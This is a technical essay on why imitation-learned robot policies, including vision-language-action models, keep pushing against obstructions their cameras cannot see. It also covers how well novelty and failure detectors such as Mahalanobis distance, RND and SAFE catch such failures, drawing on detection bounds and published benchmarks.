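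## Why a policy keeps pushing against an obstruction it has not seen

A person sliding the tray would feel it jam on the screw and stop. A robot with a learned policy may keep pushing. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Before contact, the robot's observations have almost the same distribution with the obstruction as without it.
2. So no policy or detector that uses only those observations can reliably tell the two cases apart.
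3. After contact, the observations may differ, but the training data contain few or no examples of being blocked.
4. So the policy repeats an action that suits the unobstructed case.

Only the step from similar observations to poor detection is a mathematical result. The other steps depend on the robot, its sensors and its data, and can be false.

### What a picture can reveal before contact

"Almost the same distribution" needs a measure. Let $P$ be the distribution of the robot's observations over runs with a clean runner, and $Q$ the distribution over runs with the screw, both up to the moment of contact. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ give to any one set of observations $A$:

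$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{A}\,\big[\,Q(A) - P(A)\,\big].$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

A detector divides all possible observations into those that trigger an alarm and those that don't. Let $A$ now be the set that triggers one, and suppose for simplicity that every run with the screw fails and every run without it succeeds. The true-positive rate is then $Q(A)$ and the false-positive rate is $P(A)$, so

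$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = Q(A) - P(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The bound holds because the distance is a maximum over all sets, and the detector's alarm set is one of them. A detector that makes random choices does no better, since it only averages over several such sets. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same bound on an attacker's success and credits it to the literature on hypothesis testing.

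If the distance is 0.02 and the operators accept false alarms on 5% of good runs, the detector can catch at most 7% of the screws. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of all runs would catch 5% of them, so using the pictures raises the detection rate by at most two percentage points.

A better image encoder cannot raise this limit. Suppose a network $g$ turns each image $o$ into a code $g(o)$, and the detector raises an alarm when the code falls in some set $B$. The images whose codes fall in $B$ are themselves a set of images, which the maximum above already covers. Therefore

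$$\mathrm{TV}\big(g(P),\,g(Q)\big) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where $g(P)$ and $g(Q)$ are the distributions of the codes. Encoding can lose the difference between the two cases, but cannot add to it. The same reasoning applies to the policy, which turns observations into actions. If the distance is 0.02, the screw can raise the probability of any particular response before contact, such as slowing down, by at most two percentage points.

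In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) measure how much task-relevant information a sensor provides and use it to calculate an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy that relies on that sensor. One of their examples is obstacle avoidance with a noisy depth sensor.

The figure of 0.02 is an assumption, though it seems plausible for a screw head that changes one pixel by a few brightness levels. Engineers could check it by photographing the rack several hundred times with the screw and several hundred times without it, training a classifier to separate the two sets, and testing it on new photographs. The classifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate estimates a minimum for the distance. If the classifier fails, that is weaker evidence, because a better one might succeed.

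Such a test might succeed through indirect cues. A loose screw may be too small to see while the runner it used to hold sags visibly. If half of the racks with a protruding screw sagged and almost none of the others did, the distance would be about 0.5, and the ceiling at 5% false alarms would rise from 7% to about 55%. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) studied similar cues in simulation, with a robot that combines a vision-language model's predictions about hidden physics with measurements by touch. The model helped most when the picture showed something that early touches could not, such as a visible catch or the likely weight of a lid. These cues give only a probability, because some sagging runners are clear and some screws come loose without any sag.

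Faint evidence could also add up over many images. With $n$ independent images, the distance is at most $1-(1-0.02)^n$, so it takes at least 114 images to reach 0.9. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), which concerns a different detection problem, gives a lower bound of $1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$ for $n$ independent samples with single-sample distance $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.02$, about 15,000 images are always enough. At 30 images a second, collecting enough images would take between about 4 seconds and 8 minutes.

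Images from a fixed camera are not independent, however. A scratch that looks like a screw head in the first image looks like one in the next thousand too. Taking more images averages out the sensor's noise, but not the differences between racks, which the detector has to distinguish from a screw.

### What the demonstrations leave out

After contact, the mathematical limit matters much less. If the observations include motor currents or the joints' lag behind their commands, the distance between clear and obstructed runs could be close to 1. The policy's response then depends on its training data.

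Demonstrators mostly record successful runs, so the data can easily lack jams even when everyone knows about the obstruction. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes an experiment with an obstacle in the middle of the direct route. A controller that went straight ahead failed, and was in contact with the obstacle on 179 of its 475 steps. The two training demonstrations went around it with a sideways offset of about 15 cm, and neither recorded any contact. A policy trained on them has examples of avoiding the obstacle, but none of what to do after hitting it.

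Demonstrations of recovery help only if the policy also receives something that distinguishes a jammed tray from a free one, such as joint torque or a record of recent motion. Suppose engineers add 20 demonstrations in which a person feels the tray jam and backs off. If the policy receives only single images, the training data now pairs much the same image with "push" in 120 demonstrations and "back off" in 20. A network fitted to minimise absolute error outputs the median recorded action, which is still "push". A policy that samples from the recorded actions would back off about one time in seven, even when the runners are clean.

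Randomised simulation can supply far more failures than a person would care to demonstrate. Invisible blocks in random places would cover many obstructions, such as screws, glue and cable ties, without the programmer having to think of each one. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a walking robot to react to invisible obstacles and pits, and the resulting policy also worked on a real robot that was completely blind to obstacles. This approach makes up for the lack of blocked examples, but the robot still has to touch something before it can detect an obstruction.

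Larger datasets help a policy handle obstructions to the extent that they contain blocked motion and the signals that reveal it, so ten thousand more clean insertions would mainly improve its performance when nothing is in the way.

### From contact to failure

The tray robot's policy keeps pushing because the image of the jammed tray still resembles those in its demonstrations, where the next action was always to push. The lack of blocked examples does not explain this by itself, since a policy's output on unfamiliar input could be anything.

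The resulting force depends on the low-level controller. Many arm controllers behave like a spring between the commanded position and the actual one. If the spring's stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the policy always commands a point 5 mm beyond the tray's current position, the arm pushes with a steady 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. If the software instead adds each 5 mm step to the previous command, the command is 50 mm ahead of the tray after ten steps. The force is then 50 newtons and keeps rising until the motors reach a limit.

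*Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) recorded the rising kind while VLAs inserted plugs into sockets. When the plug was misaligned, it pressed against the rim of the socket, and the force rose and then levelled off at a high value. No foreign object was involved, but the plug met a rigid stop much as the tray does.

An arm can also alternate between pushing and pulling back. The tray may tilt as it jams, which makes the camera image look like an earlier stage of the task, so the policy pulls back to align it. The image then looks normal again, and the policy pushes. Published examples of such loops come from other kinds of failure. In *Distracted Robot* (2025), which tested policies in cluttered scenes, one robot repeatedly grasped and released a drink can without lifting it.

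Alternatively, the robot may continue as if the step had succeeded. *CLAP* (2026) adds pressure feedback to a suction gripper and compares it with VLAs that have no contact signal. When those VLAs missed a grasp, they typically carried out the rest of the movement with nothing in the gripper. The tray robot could make a similar mistake if its gripper hides how far a jammed tray is from full insertion. It would let go and retract, leaving the tray sticking out of the rack. Pressure feedback does not prevent every such mistake. When several finished stacks of blocks obstructed the view, *CLAP*'s policy sometimes stopped early as though the task were complete, and the pressure readings did not reveal the mistake because the contact was normal.

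Robots seldom get out of such states unaided. *CoachSI* (2026) studied long simulated household tasks with a VLA and a world action model, a policy that predicts future observations as well as actions. Their success rates on single-step tasks were 86.2% and 79.2%, but once a long task had stalled, 97% of continuations made no further progress within 320 steps. Replacing the overall instruction with the correct next step made completion of the next subgoal 4.6 times as likely, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. This implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so most of the stalled robots stayed stalled even with the right instruction. These stalls could happen without a physical obstruction, and the right instruction would not remove an obstruction such as a screw.

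### How small errors grow

A jam can also disturb the rest of the scene. If the tray tilts or the gripper slips, the arm continues from a position that no demonstration contained, so its next action is likely to be worse than usual. Researchers call this buildup of mistakes compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast mistakes can add up when a policy's own actions influence its later inputs. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step as long as it stays on the demonstrator's path, and in the worst case gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong actions is at most

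$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

When one mistake leads to others, the total number of wrong actions can grow with the square of the task's length. A policy with a 0.1% error rate per step could then take about 80 wrong actions over 400 steps, compared with 0.4 if mistakes did not spread.

For years this quadratic growth seemed to be the price of learning from recorded demonstrations alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it comes from the way the policy is fitted and analysed. They considered policies trained with log loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Let $R$ be the largest possible total reward, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. Leaving out constants, the guaranteed gap between expert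 and policy shrinks from

$$\frac{R\,T \log|\Pi|}{n} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

If every step can earn up to one point, then $R = T$ and quadratic growth becomes linear. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the policy worse relative to the expert.

The result assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step and that the candidate policies include the expert's. The second assumption can fail at the rack because a demonstrator who leans over and spots the screw acts on information missing from the camera image, so no function of that image reproduces those actions.

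In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) object that such guarantees suit discrete choices, such as the next word in a text, better than motor commands. The earlier analysis depends on the learned policy matching the expert exactly, which almost never happens when the expert is deterministic and actions are continuous. They construct tasks in which the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially and both the expert and the learned policy are smooth and deterministic. Even then, the learned policy's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

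The proof uses two systems, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which one it is controlling. Each expert's actions stabilise its own system but destabilise the other, so any policy the learner chooses fails in at least one of them. The screw poses a similar problem because the recorded data fit two worlds that require different actions.

Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways around their result. Action chunks and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states can help. So can diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In their simulation, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than a simple network, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced it further. But longer chunks delay the policy's response to a jam.

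These theories all assume that the robot works in the same environment where the demonstrations were collected. They explain how a tilted tray can lead to worse problems, but a stuck tray can stay stuck without any compounding error.

An experiment with faulty joints is closer to the case of the screw. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked a joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the VLA continue the task. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the VLA completed the task, even though the arm was working normally again. If an obstruction has the same effect, stopping early also gives the policy a better chance of finishing once someone has removed the obstruction.

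### Memory, and policies that copy themselves

A policy with memory should have an advantage at the screw, because its input shows that the tray has stopped moving. But adding past observations has often made imitation learning worse. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, explain this with a car at a red light. The expert brakes for many frames, then presses the throttle for many more after the light turns green. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is right on every frame except the one where the light changes, so it scores very well in training. When it drives the car itself, it keeps repeating its own braking and never moves off.

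A policy is more likely to learn to copy its previous action when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and it can work out the previous action from its input, for instance by comparing the last two frames. Wen and colleagues tested for copying on six simulated control tasks. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it, and compared its error on the expert's runs and on the imitator's. The imitator's actions were easier to predict on all six tasks, and on the humanoid task the error was about 38 times smaller than for the expert. Some imitators of a simulated running robot never started to move.

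Sliding a tray meets both conditions. If a demonstration contains 60 pushes in a row, copying the previous action is right 59 times. A policy that has learned to copy would keep pushing after the tray jams, even though its input contains evidence that the tray has stopped.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the opposite failure, with a related cause. Some simulated cars stopped and then stayed still until time ran out. The policy received one image and the car's speed. In the training data a stationary car nearly always stays stationary, so the policy learned to associate low speed with no throttle. The share of runs that failed this way rose when the training data increased from 2 to 100 hours of driving.

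Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem. This encourages the network to use visual cues such as free road ahead. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still stopped and never started again.

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal encoding. They train the encoder to prevent this recovery while keeping any information that the previous action shares with the next one. This method improved results on a range of simulated tasks.

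Newer systems have much longer memories. According to Understanding AI, the latest model from Physical Intelligence can retain up to 15 minutes of observations by compressing earlier ones into text. That would help at the screw if the text recorded that the tray had stopped moving and the training data linked such a record to a different action.

A policy can also use memory to work out why its motion was blocked. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a policy called AMP1, which writes out its reasoning as it works. In one simulated episode, the arm was reaching towards a shelf when it hit a beam that did not appear in any of its camera images. AMP1 inferred from the blocked motion that there was a beam and kept the arm below it. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a policy must repeat a blocked action, but it is a single, selected episode, and the paper's account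 of it does not give AMP1's success rate in such cases. AMP1 made the inference only after contact, so the limit on detecting obstructions from camera images still holds.

### Tests of VLAs under physical disturbance

Recent robustness tests of VLAs rarely put anything in the robot's way. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the simulated LIBERO tasks in seven ways: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instructions, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of objects. It tested ten models. One of them, $\pi_0$, succeeded in 94.2% of the original tasks, but in 15.8% with a different viewpoint and 6.6% with a different starting pose. It still succeeded in 70.4% with a different layout.

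The layout changes either added visible, distracting objects or moved the target. Several models performed well with the extra objects but much worse when the target moved, which suggests they had memorised positions. When Fei and colleagues named a different target in the instruction, the models tended to carry out the original action anyway. A policy that repeats a learned action in this way would also keep pushing an arm against a screw that blocked it.

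Those scores are now out of date. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for its own model, 2.1 points above $\pi_{0.5}$, and 96.2% with altered starting poses. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements remain difficult. Better scores on the seven disturbances are poor evidence of how a policy handles obstructions, because none of the seven blocks the arm with something the cameras cannot show.

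*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 simulated tasks and 19 disturbances, with 200 attempts for each combination. Eleven of the disturbances change how the scene looks, four change the instruction, three change the size or starting position of objects, and the last applies all of these at once. None adds a hidden obstruction. *RobustVLA* (2025) includes physical disturbances but models them as noise, a constant bias, random flips or sudden spikes in the commands. An obstruction such as a screw leaves the command unchanged but blocks motion in one direction for as long as the arm pushes.

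Jo and colleagues' joint faults behave more like that. With one joint locked, the average success of $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO fell from 96.6% to 48.4%, ranging from zero to 87% depending on the joint. A locked joint can put the goal out of reach, so some of those failures were unavoidable. Friction is a fairer test because every position stays reachable, and success still fell to 55.1% when joint friction was scaled up 300 times. RobustVLA, which trains policies to be robust to disturbed commands, did not help with a locked joint, where success was 47.5%. Jo and colleagues' own correction module, which uses the recent motion of the joints, raised it to 55.2%. These faults are invisible to the cameras, but they affect the robot wherever it moves, whereas a screw blocks one spot.

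Policies also struggle with obstacles in plain view. *VLA-Δ* (2026) trained a model with written descriptions of obstacles to avoid, and it succeeded in 42.5% of 40 real-world attempts at an obstacle-avoidance task, the best result of the methods compared. *Distracted Robot* found high collision rates in clutter and concluded that the policies lacked effective obstacle avoidance. Policies also have trouble controlling force when there is no obstacle. In *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026), publicly available VLAs moved simulated objects successfully in 48.3% of attempts on one set of tasks, but only 13.5% of attempts succeeded without a grip hard enough to damage the object.

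A policy that touches an unexpected surface does not always keep pushing against it. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) placed policies in front of a mirror, which is a borderline case of an unseen obstruction because its surface is solid but the image shows open space behind it. One condition switched off only the collisions between robot and mirror, to separate the effect of the misleading image from that of the physical surface. In selected episodes, one policy touched the mirror, repositioned the arm and then moved its object.

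The closest test to a hidden obstruction is in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026). A robot opened a drawer and then had to push a plate, with the open drawer in the path of its arm. Even though the arm first returned to its starting position, it hit the drawer in all ten trials. The experimenters then erased the drawer from the camera images while leaving it physically open. The arm again hit the drawer in all ten trials and never completed the task. When they physically closed the drawer, the robot succeeded in all ten trials.

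This result covers one policy and one obstruction in a single pair of tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often VLAs would fail on a screw. The comparison between the two open-drawer conditions is more informative, because the arm hit the drawer every time, even when the cameras showed it and the policy could have avoided it. Given the limit on detection, no camera-based policy could have avoided the drawer when it was erased from the images. Across all 640 states in the study, restoring the picture improved success by a statistically insignificant 1.7 percentage points, while restoring the physical scene improved it by 10.0.

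## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A novelty score measures how much an observation differs from the training data. Monitoring software computes it each time the policy runs. The main attraction of novelty scores is that engineers can fit most of them to successful runs alone, without having to make a robot fail on screws, dried glue and cable ties to collect examples.

Scores usually take as input the policy's features, the intermediate numbers that the network computes when it maps an observation to an action. Below, $z$ is the list of features from one time step.

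### Distance from the demonstrations

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data, and takes the shape of the cloud into account. If the training features have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

$$d_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

The inverse matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary more.

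Suppose the tray robot's policy had only two features. The first, $z_1$, follows how far the arm has reached forward, and the second, $z_2$, follows how far the tray has entered the rack. Both are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tray moves with the arm in the demonstrations, so the features are correlated, say by 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d_M(z)^2 = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 1.6\,z_1 z_2}{0.36}.$$

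Near the end of a normal insertion, both features are 1.5 and the Mahalanobis distance is 1.58. If the gripper slips off the tray halfway and the arm keeps moving, the features are 1.5 and 0, and the distance rises to 2.5 because the arm and the tray no longer move together. Straight-line distance would wrongly rank the normal insertion as more unusual, at 2.12 compared with 1.5 for the slip.

When the screw jams the tray halfway, the arm stops too. Both features then equal their average of 0. The distance is therefore also 0, the lowest possible value, so the jam scores as more familiar than a completed insertion.

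A single mean and covariance describe one oval cloud, whereas a task with separate stages may produce several clouds with empty space between them. A nearest-neighbour score handles this by averaging the distances from $z$ to the few closest training points, but it requires storing all the training points. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a large simulated benchmark, a nearest-neighbour score needed about 3 gigabytes of storage and 369 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.3 gigabytes and 5 milliseconds for Mahalanobis distance.

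### Prediction error, density and disagreement

Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. One, $g$, has random weights that never change. Engineers train the other, $\hat g_\theta$, to reproduce the output of $g$ on the training features. The score is the remaining error:

$$s_{\text{RND}}(z) = \lVert \hat g_\theta(z) - g(z) \rVert^2.$$

The error is small on familiar features because training has reduced it there. On unfamiliar features, the two networks' outputs need not match, so the error is usually larger, but it can stay small if the trained network generalises well.

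A density score uses a model of how probable each set of features is, and takes $s(z) = -\log p_\theta(z)$. One kind of density model, a normalising flow, is a reversible network $T$ that turns the training features into Gaussian noise. Its density is

$$\log p_\theta(z) = \log \mathcal{N}(T(z);\,0, I) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial T}{\partial z} \right|.$$

The first term measures how ordinary the resulting noise is, and the second corrects for how the network stretches or squeezes space around $z$. LogpZO, a score used in several tests below, uses only the first term. If $T$ only shifted and rescaled the features to remove their mean and correlations, this term would be a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. LogpZO can therefore be seen as a Mahalanobis distance for clouds with more complicated shapes.

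An ensemble score measures how much $K$ separately trained networks disagree about the same observation:

$$s_{\text{ens}}(o) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(o) - \bar f(o) \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is their average output. Running five copies of a policy with several billion parameters is expensive. A cheaper version trains several small output layers on one shared set of features, but then every member of the ensemble lacks whatever those features leave out.

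### Why scores use features instead of pixels

A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and a covariance matrix for them would have about 425 billion distinct entries. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes Mahalanobis distance on 1,056 features, 1,024 from camera images and 32 from the robot's pose. The policy generates its actions from the same features.

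This choice also makes the score more relevant to the robot's behaviour. A passing shadow can change thousands of pixels but barely affect the features, in which case it barely affects the actions either. A pixel-based score could raise a false alarm.

A drawback of using features is that they can omit the information needed to detect an obstruction. Training keeps information that helps predict the demonstrator's actions. None of the 120 tray demonstrations depended on a bump in the runner, so training doesn't encourage the network to represent one. A VLA may do better because of its web training.

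Podolinsky and colleagues average the features over all the patches of each camera image, which can weaken the signal again. If a network divides the image into 256 patches and the screw changes only one, averaging makes that change 256 times smaller. The bound on total variation distance implies that no later calculation can restore information the features have lost.

### The tray before and after contact

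Before contact, the screw barely changes the features. Suppose the tray is a little short of halfway, with both features at −0.5, and the screw head shifts one of them to −0.49. The Mahalanobis distance falls from 0.527 to 0.522, so the scene looks very slightly more ordinary with the screw than without it. The RND error and the density could each rise or fall by a tiny amount, and the members of an ensemble trained on clean runners still agree. Normal variation between clean racks would be much larger than any of these changes.

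After the tray jams, the four scores depend on what the features contain. The current image and the joint positions both look normal when the tray is halfway along the runner, so if the features come only from these, all four scores stay low for as long as the arm pushes, unless the tray tilts.

Adding joint torque to the features helps less than one might expect. For data from the training distribution, the average squared Mahalanobis distance equals the number of features, so with 1,056 features a typical distance is about 32.5. Suppose one feature is torque, uncorrelated with the others, and the jam pushes it ten standard deviations above its mean. The squared distance then rises by 100, from 1,056 to 1,156, but the distance rises only from 32.5 to 34.0.

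If the features were Gaussian, the squared distance would have a standard deviation of about 46 even in normal operation. A torque reading ten standard deviations from normal would therefore raise the combined score by only about two of the score's standard deviations, whereas a separate check on torque would show the full ten.

Engineers can also compute one score for several successive frames, which makes the jam much easier to detect because the sequence is out-of-distribution even when no single frame is.

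### A robot stuck outside the bowl

Ingelhag and colleagues studied Mahalanobis distance on a robot that scoops rice from one bowl into another. They trained three policies on 20, 40 and 60 demonstrations. An operator then watched the 20-demonstration policy and took over with a virtual-reality controller when it was about to spill rice or do something else undesirable. The software recorded each takeover, along with the observations just before it, as new training data. Two rounds of 20 takeovers produced two more policies.

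Each of the five policies had ten 45-second trials. The policy trained on 20 demonstrations moved an average of 4.0 grams of rice, and the one trained on 60 moved 41.0 grams. The policy trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers moved 49.2 grams, although the total length of its training recordings was 46% shorter than that of the 60 full demonstrations.

Mahalanobis distance was highest on average for the worst policy but similar for the two best. Ingelhag and colleagues conclude that the distance does not predict task performance exactly but does identify some undesirable states.

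The main evidence for the second point is one trial. About 25 seconds in, the 20-demonstration policy moved the spoon outside the target bowl, where it stayed stuck until the end. The policy's distance peaked at around 160, roughly five times the typical value for 1,056 features. The two best policies started the same trial at around 40, and the best one stayed below 100 throughout. Both peaked at the end, when the robot stopped abruptly and the camera shook.

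The distance also stayed constant whenever the image did not change. This robot's score stayed high because it got stuck in an unfamiliar place, but the score would stay low if a tray jammed halfway along its runner, which is a familiar position.

The comparison between 40 and 160 is rough because each policy has its own features. A small training set can also inflate the distance. The 20 demonstrations last 272 seconds, which would be about 8,200 frames at 30 frames a second, and the covariance matrix has 558,096 distinct entries to estimate from them. The study did not set an alarm threshold or count false alarms, so it does not show how well the distance would work as a detector.

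### Learning from failures as well

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* measured how well its method, FAIL-Detect, detects failures. FAIL-Detect fits a score to successful runs and then sets an alarm threshold by conformal prediction. In simulation, the best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% across the scores it tried. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. For example, a detector that catches 76% of failures and raises false alarms on 24% of successful runs would reach 76%. This is a respectable result without any examples of failure, but it is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best result for each score. The best alarms came, on average, before a successful run would have finished, but an arm could still push for several seconds before the alarm.

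FAIL-Detect's tests used policies trained for a single task. *SAFE* (2025) argues that its approach suits VLAs less well, because a VLA often receives new tasks and a new task is not in itself a failure. The paper's alternative is to train a detector on failed runs as well as successful ones. A simple version subtracts one distance from another,

$$s(z) = d(z, E_{\text{success}}) - d(z, E_{\text{failure}}),$$

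where $E_{\text{success}}$ and $E_{\text{failure}}$ are the features from each kind of run. Features score high if they are far from past successes and close to past failures.

SAFE replaces the distances with a small trained network, which comes in two versions. SAFE-MLP gives each time step a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores over the run, while SAFE-LSTM has a memory of earlier steps. The training labels record only whether a run succeeded, so nobody has to mark the moment of failure.

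The simulated tests covered several VLAs, and each test kept some tasks out of the training data. In the real-world test, a robot arm controlled by the VLA $\pi_0$-FAST performed 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. Three tasks were held out at a time. The table lists AUROC as a percentage, where 50 is no better than guessing. All the methods in the table, including the novelty scores, used failed runs.

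| Method | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 53.9 |
| Nearest neighbours (Euclidean) | 80.9 | 69.6 | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| RND | 74.6 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 45.8 |
| LogpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |

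The trained detectors were barely better than the distance measures on familiar simulated tasks, but their advantage was larger on new ones. On new tasks with the real robot, Mahalanobis distance, RND and LogpZO all performed close to chance, and even SAFE-MLP was weak.

*SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. In simulation, a failing $\pi_0$-FAST often moved the arm into strange positions outside the camera's view, so its failures on different tasks had similar features. OpenVLA, another VLA, mostly froze or shook in place when it failed. A detector trained on failures with strange arm positions might not recognise a failure in which a tray stops in an ordinary position.

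SAFE-MLP could still react to the jam because it adds up its scores. If it gives the halfway view even a small score at each step, the total keeps growing while the arm is stuck. In one real-world example, SAFE-MLP raised an alarm after the policy had frozen.

SAFE-MLP raised some alarms much earlier, flagging 40% of the failures after a single time step on simulated tasks with $\pi_0$-FAST. The robot has hardly moved by then, so these alarms can only come from the instruction or the starting scene. They may correctly identify a hard task, but they cannot be responses to an obstruction that the cameras do not show.

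SAFE's labels also have a weakness, because they mark every step of a failed run as a failure, even steps when the robot was still working normally. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tried to correct this by marking the moment when the robot first clearly went wrong. Such labels take a lot of work, so they first trained the detector on rough automatic labels based on the size and consistency of the policy's actions. They then added precise labels for the runs on which the detector was most uncertain, with a budget of 15% of all runs.

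They tested three VLAs with 50 runs on each of ten simulated tasks. Three tasks supplied the training data and seven were new. For $\pi_0$, their best detector separated failed runs from successful ones on new tasks with an AUROC of 81.8%, compared with 67.7% for SAFE-MLP. For $\pi_0$-FAST it reached 82.6%, only slightly above the 81.1% of LogpZO. For OpenVLA, the two versions of their detector reached 50.3% and 56.1%, so neither was much better than guessing.

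The precise labels account for most of the gain. With the automatic labels alone, the detector's AUROC on new $\pi_0$ tasks was 30.4%, which means it usually ranked successful runs as more suspicious than failed ones. This is possibly because $\pi_0$ often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces very consistent actions. An arm that keeps pushing a jammed tray would produce similarly consistent actions.

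### New tasks, new skills and the type of failure

Podolinsky and colleagues counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came by the time the mistake became apparent, which they determined by having a vision-language model label videos of the runs. They then averaged the share of failures caught in time over false-positive rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%, because they are no more likely to flag a failure than a success.

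They compared existing scores with their own detector, VLA-TuG, which they trained mainly on the steps before a failure. Mahalanobis distance, again with the failed runs included, was often excellent on familiar tasks. On one set of simulated tasks it scored 85.7%, the best of all the methods. But when the test tasks required a skill that was absent from the training data, such as pushing a button, its average score fell from 71.2% on familiar tasks to 15.9%, while VLA-TuG's fell from 67.8% to 39.0%. On a real robot with one of eight tasks held out, both did poorly on the new task, with Mahalanobis distance scoring 19.6% and VLA-TuG 25.8%.

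The same tests are a reason for caution about FailureSpot. On a simulated benchmark with over 200 tasks, it scored between 20% and 26% on new tasks, while SAFE-LSTM scored between 30% and 41%. But Podolinsky and colleagues had to rebuild FailureSpot from its written description because its code was not public, so their version may differ from the original.

For a robot that does only one job, the results on familiar tasks matter more, and these suggest that a simple distance measure can work well. But all of these studies held out tasks or skills, whereas the screw is a new cause of failure in a familiar task, so good results on familiar tasks do not show that a detector would catch it.

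VLA-TuG also classifies each failure by type, which could help in choosing a response. Its ten types include a missed grasp, a wrong target and a lack of progress. For the real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rare types to leave five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VLA-TuG was right 54.3% of the time on familiar tasks but only 21.7% of the time on new ones.

Those figures pool the failures from all the tests and give each failure type equal weight. When the paper instead averages accuracy over the separate tests, there is no drop. Accuracy is 57.9% on familiar tasks and 61.5% on new ones, though the second figure has a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. Each test has only one new task, and if most of the failures on that task are of one type, the detector gets nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. Missed grasps also made up 56.7% of the robot's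 failures, so always answering "missed grasp" might do about as well on this measure. The pooled figures better measure whether the detector can tell failure types apart, which it could barely do on new tasks.

None of the ten types is an obstruction. The jammed tray would probably count as a failed insertion or a lack of progress, and a person who received either message would still have to find the screw.

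### Objections in principle

Better training might improve these results, but some objections concern the whole approach, including one to density scores. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models rated the house numbers as more likely than the kind of photograph they were trained on.

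A Gaussian with 1,056 independent features shows how unfamiliar data can get a high density. The density at the centre is about $10^{229}$ times higher than at a typical data point. Yet almost all the data lie about 32.5 standard deviations from the centre, because there is far more space at that distance. An artificial input with every feature at its average would therefore have a higher density than any real observation. A blurred or blank camera image might be closer to that average than a sharp one.

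A detector could raise an alarm when the density is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. This would catch the artificial input but not the jammed tray, whose features match real frames from the demonstrations and therefore have an ordinary density.

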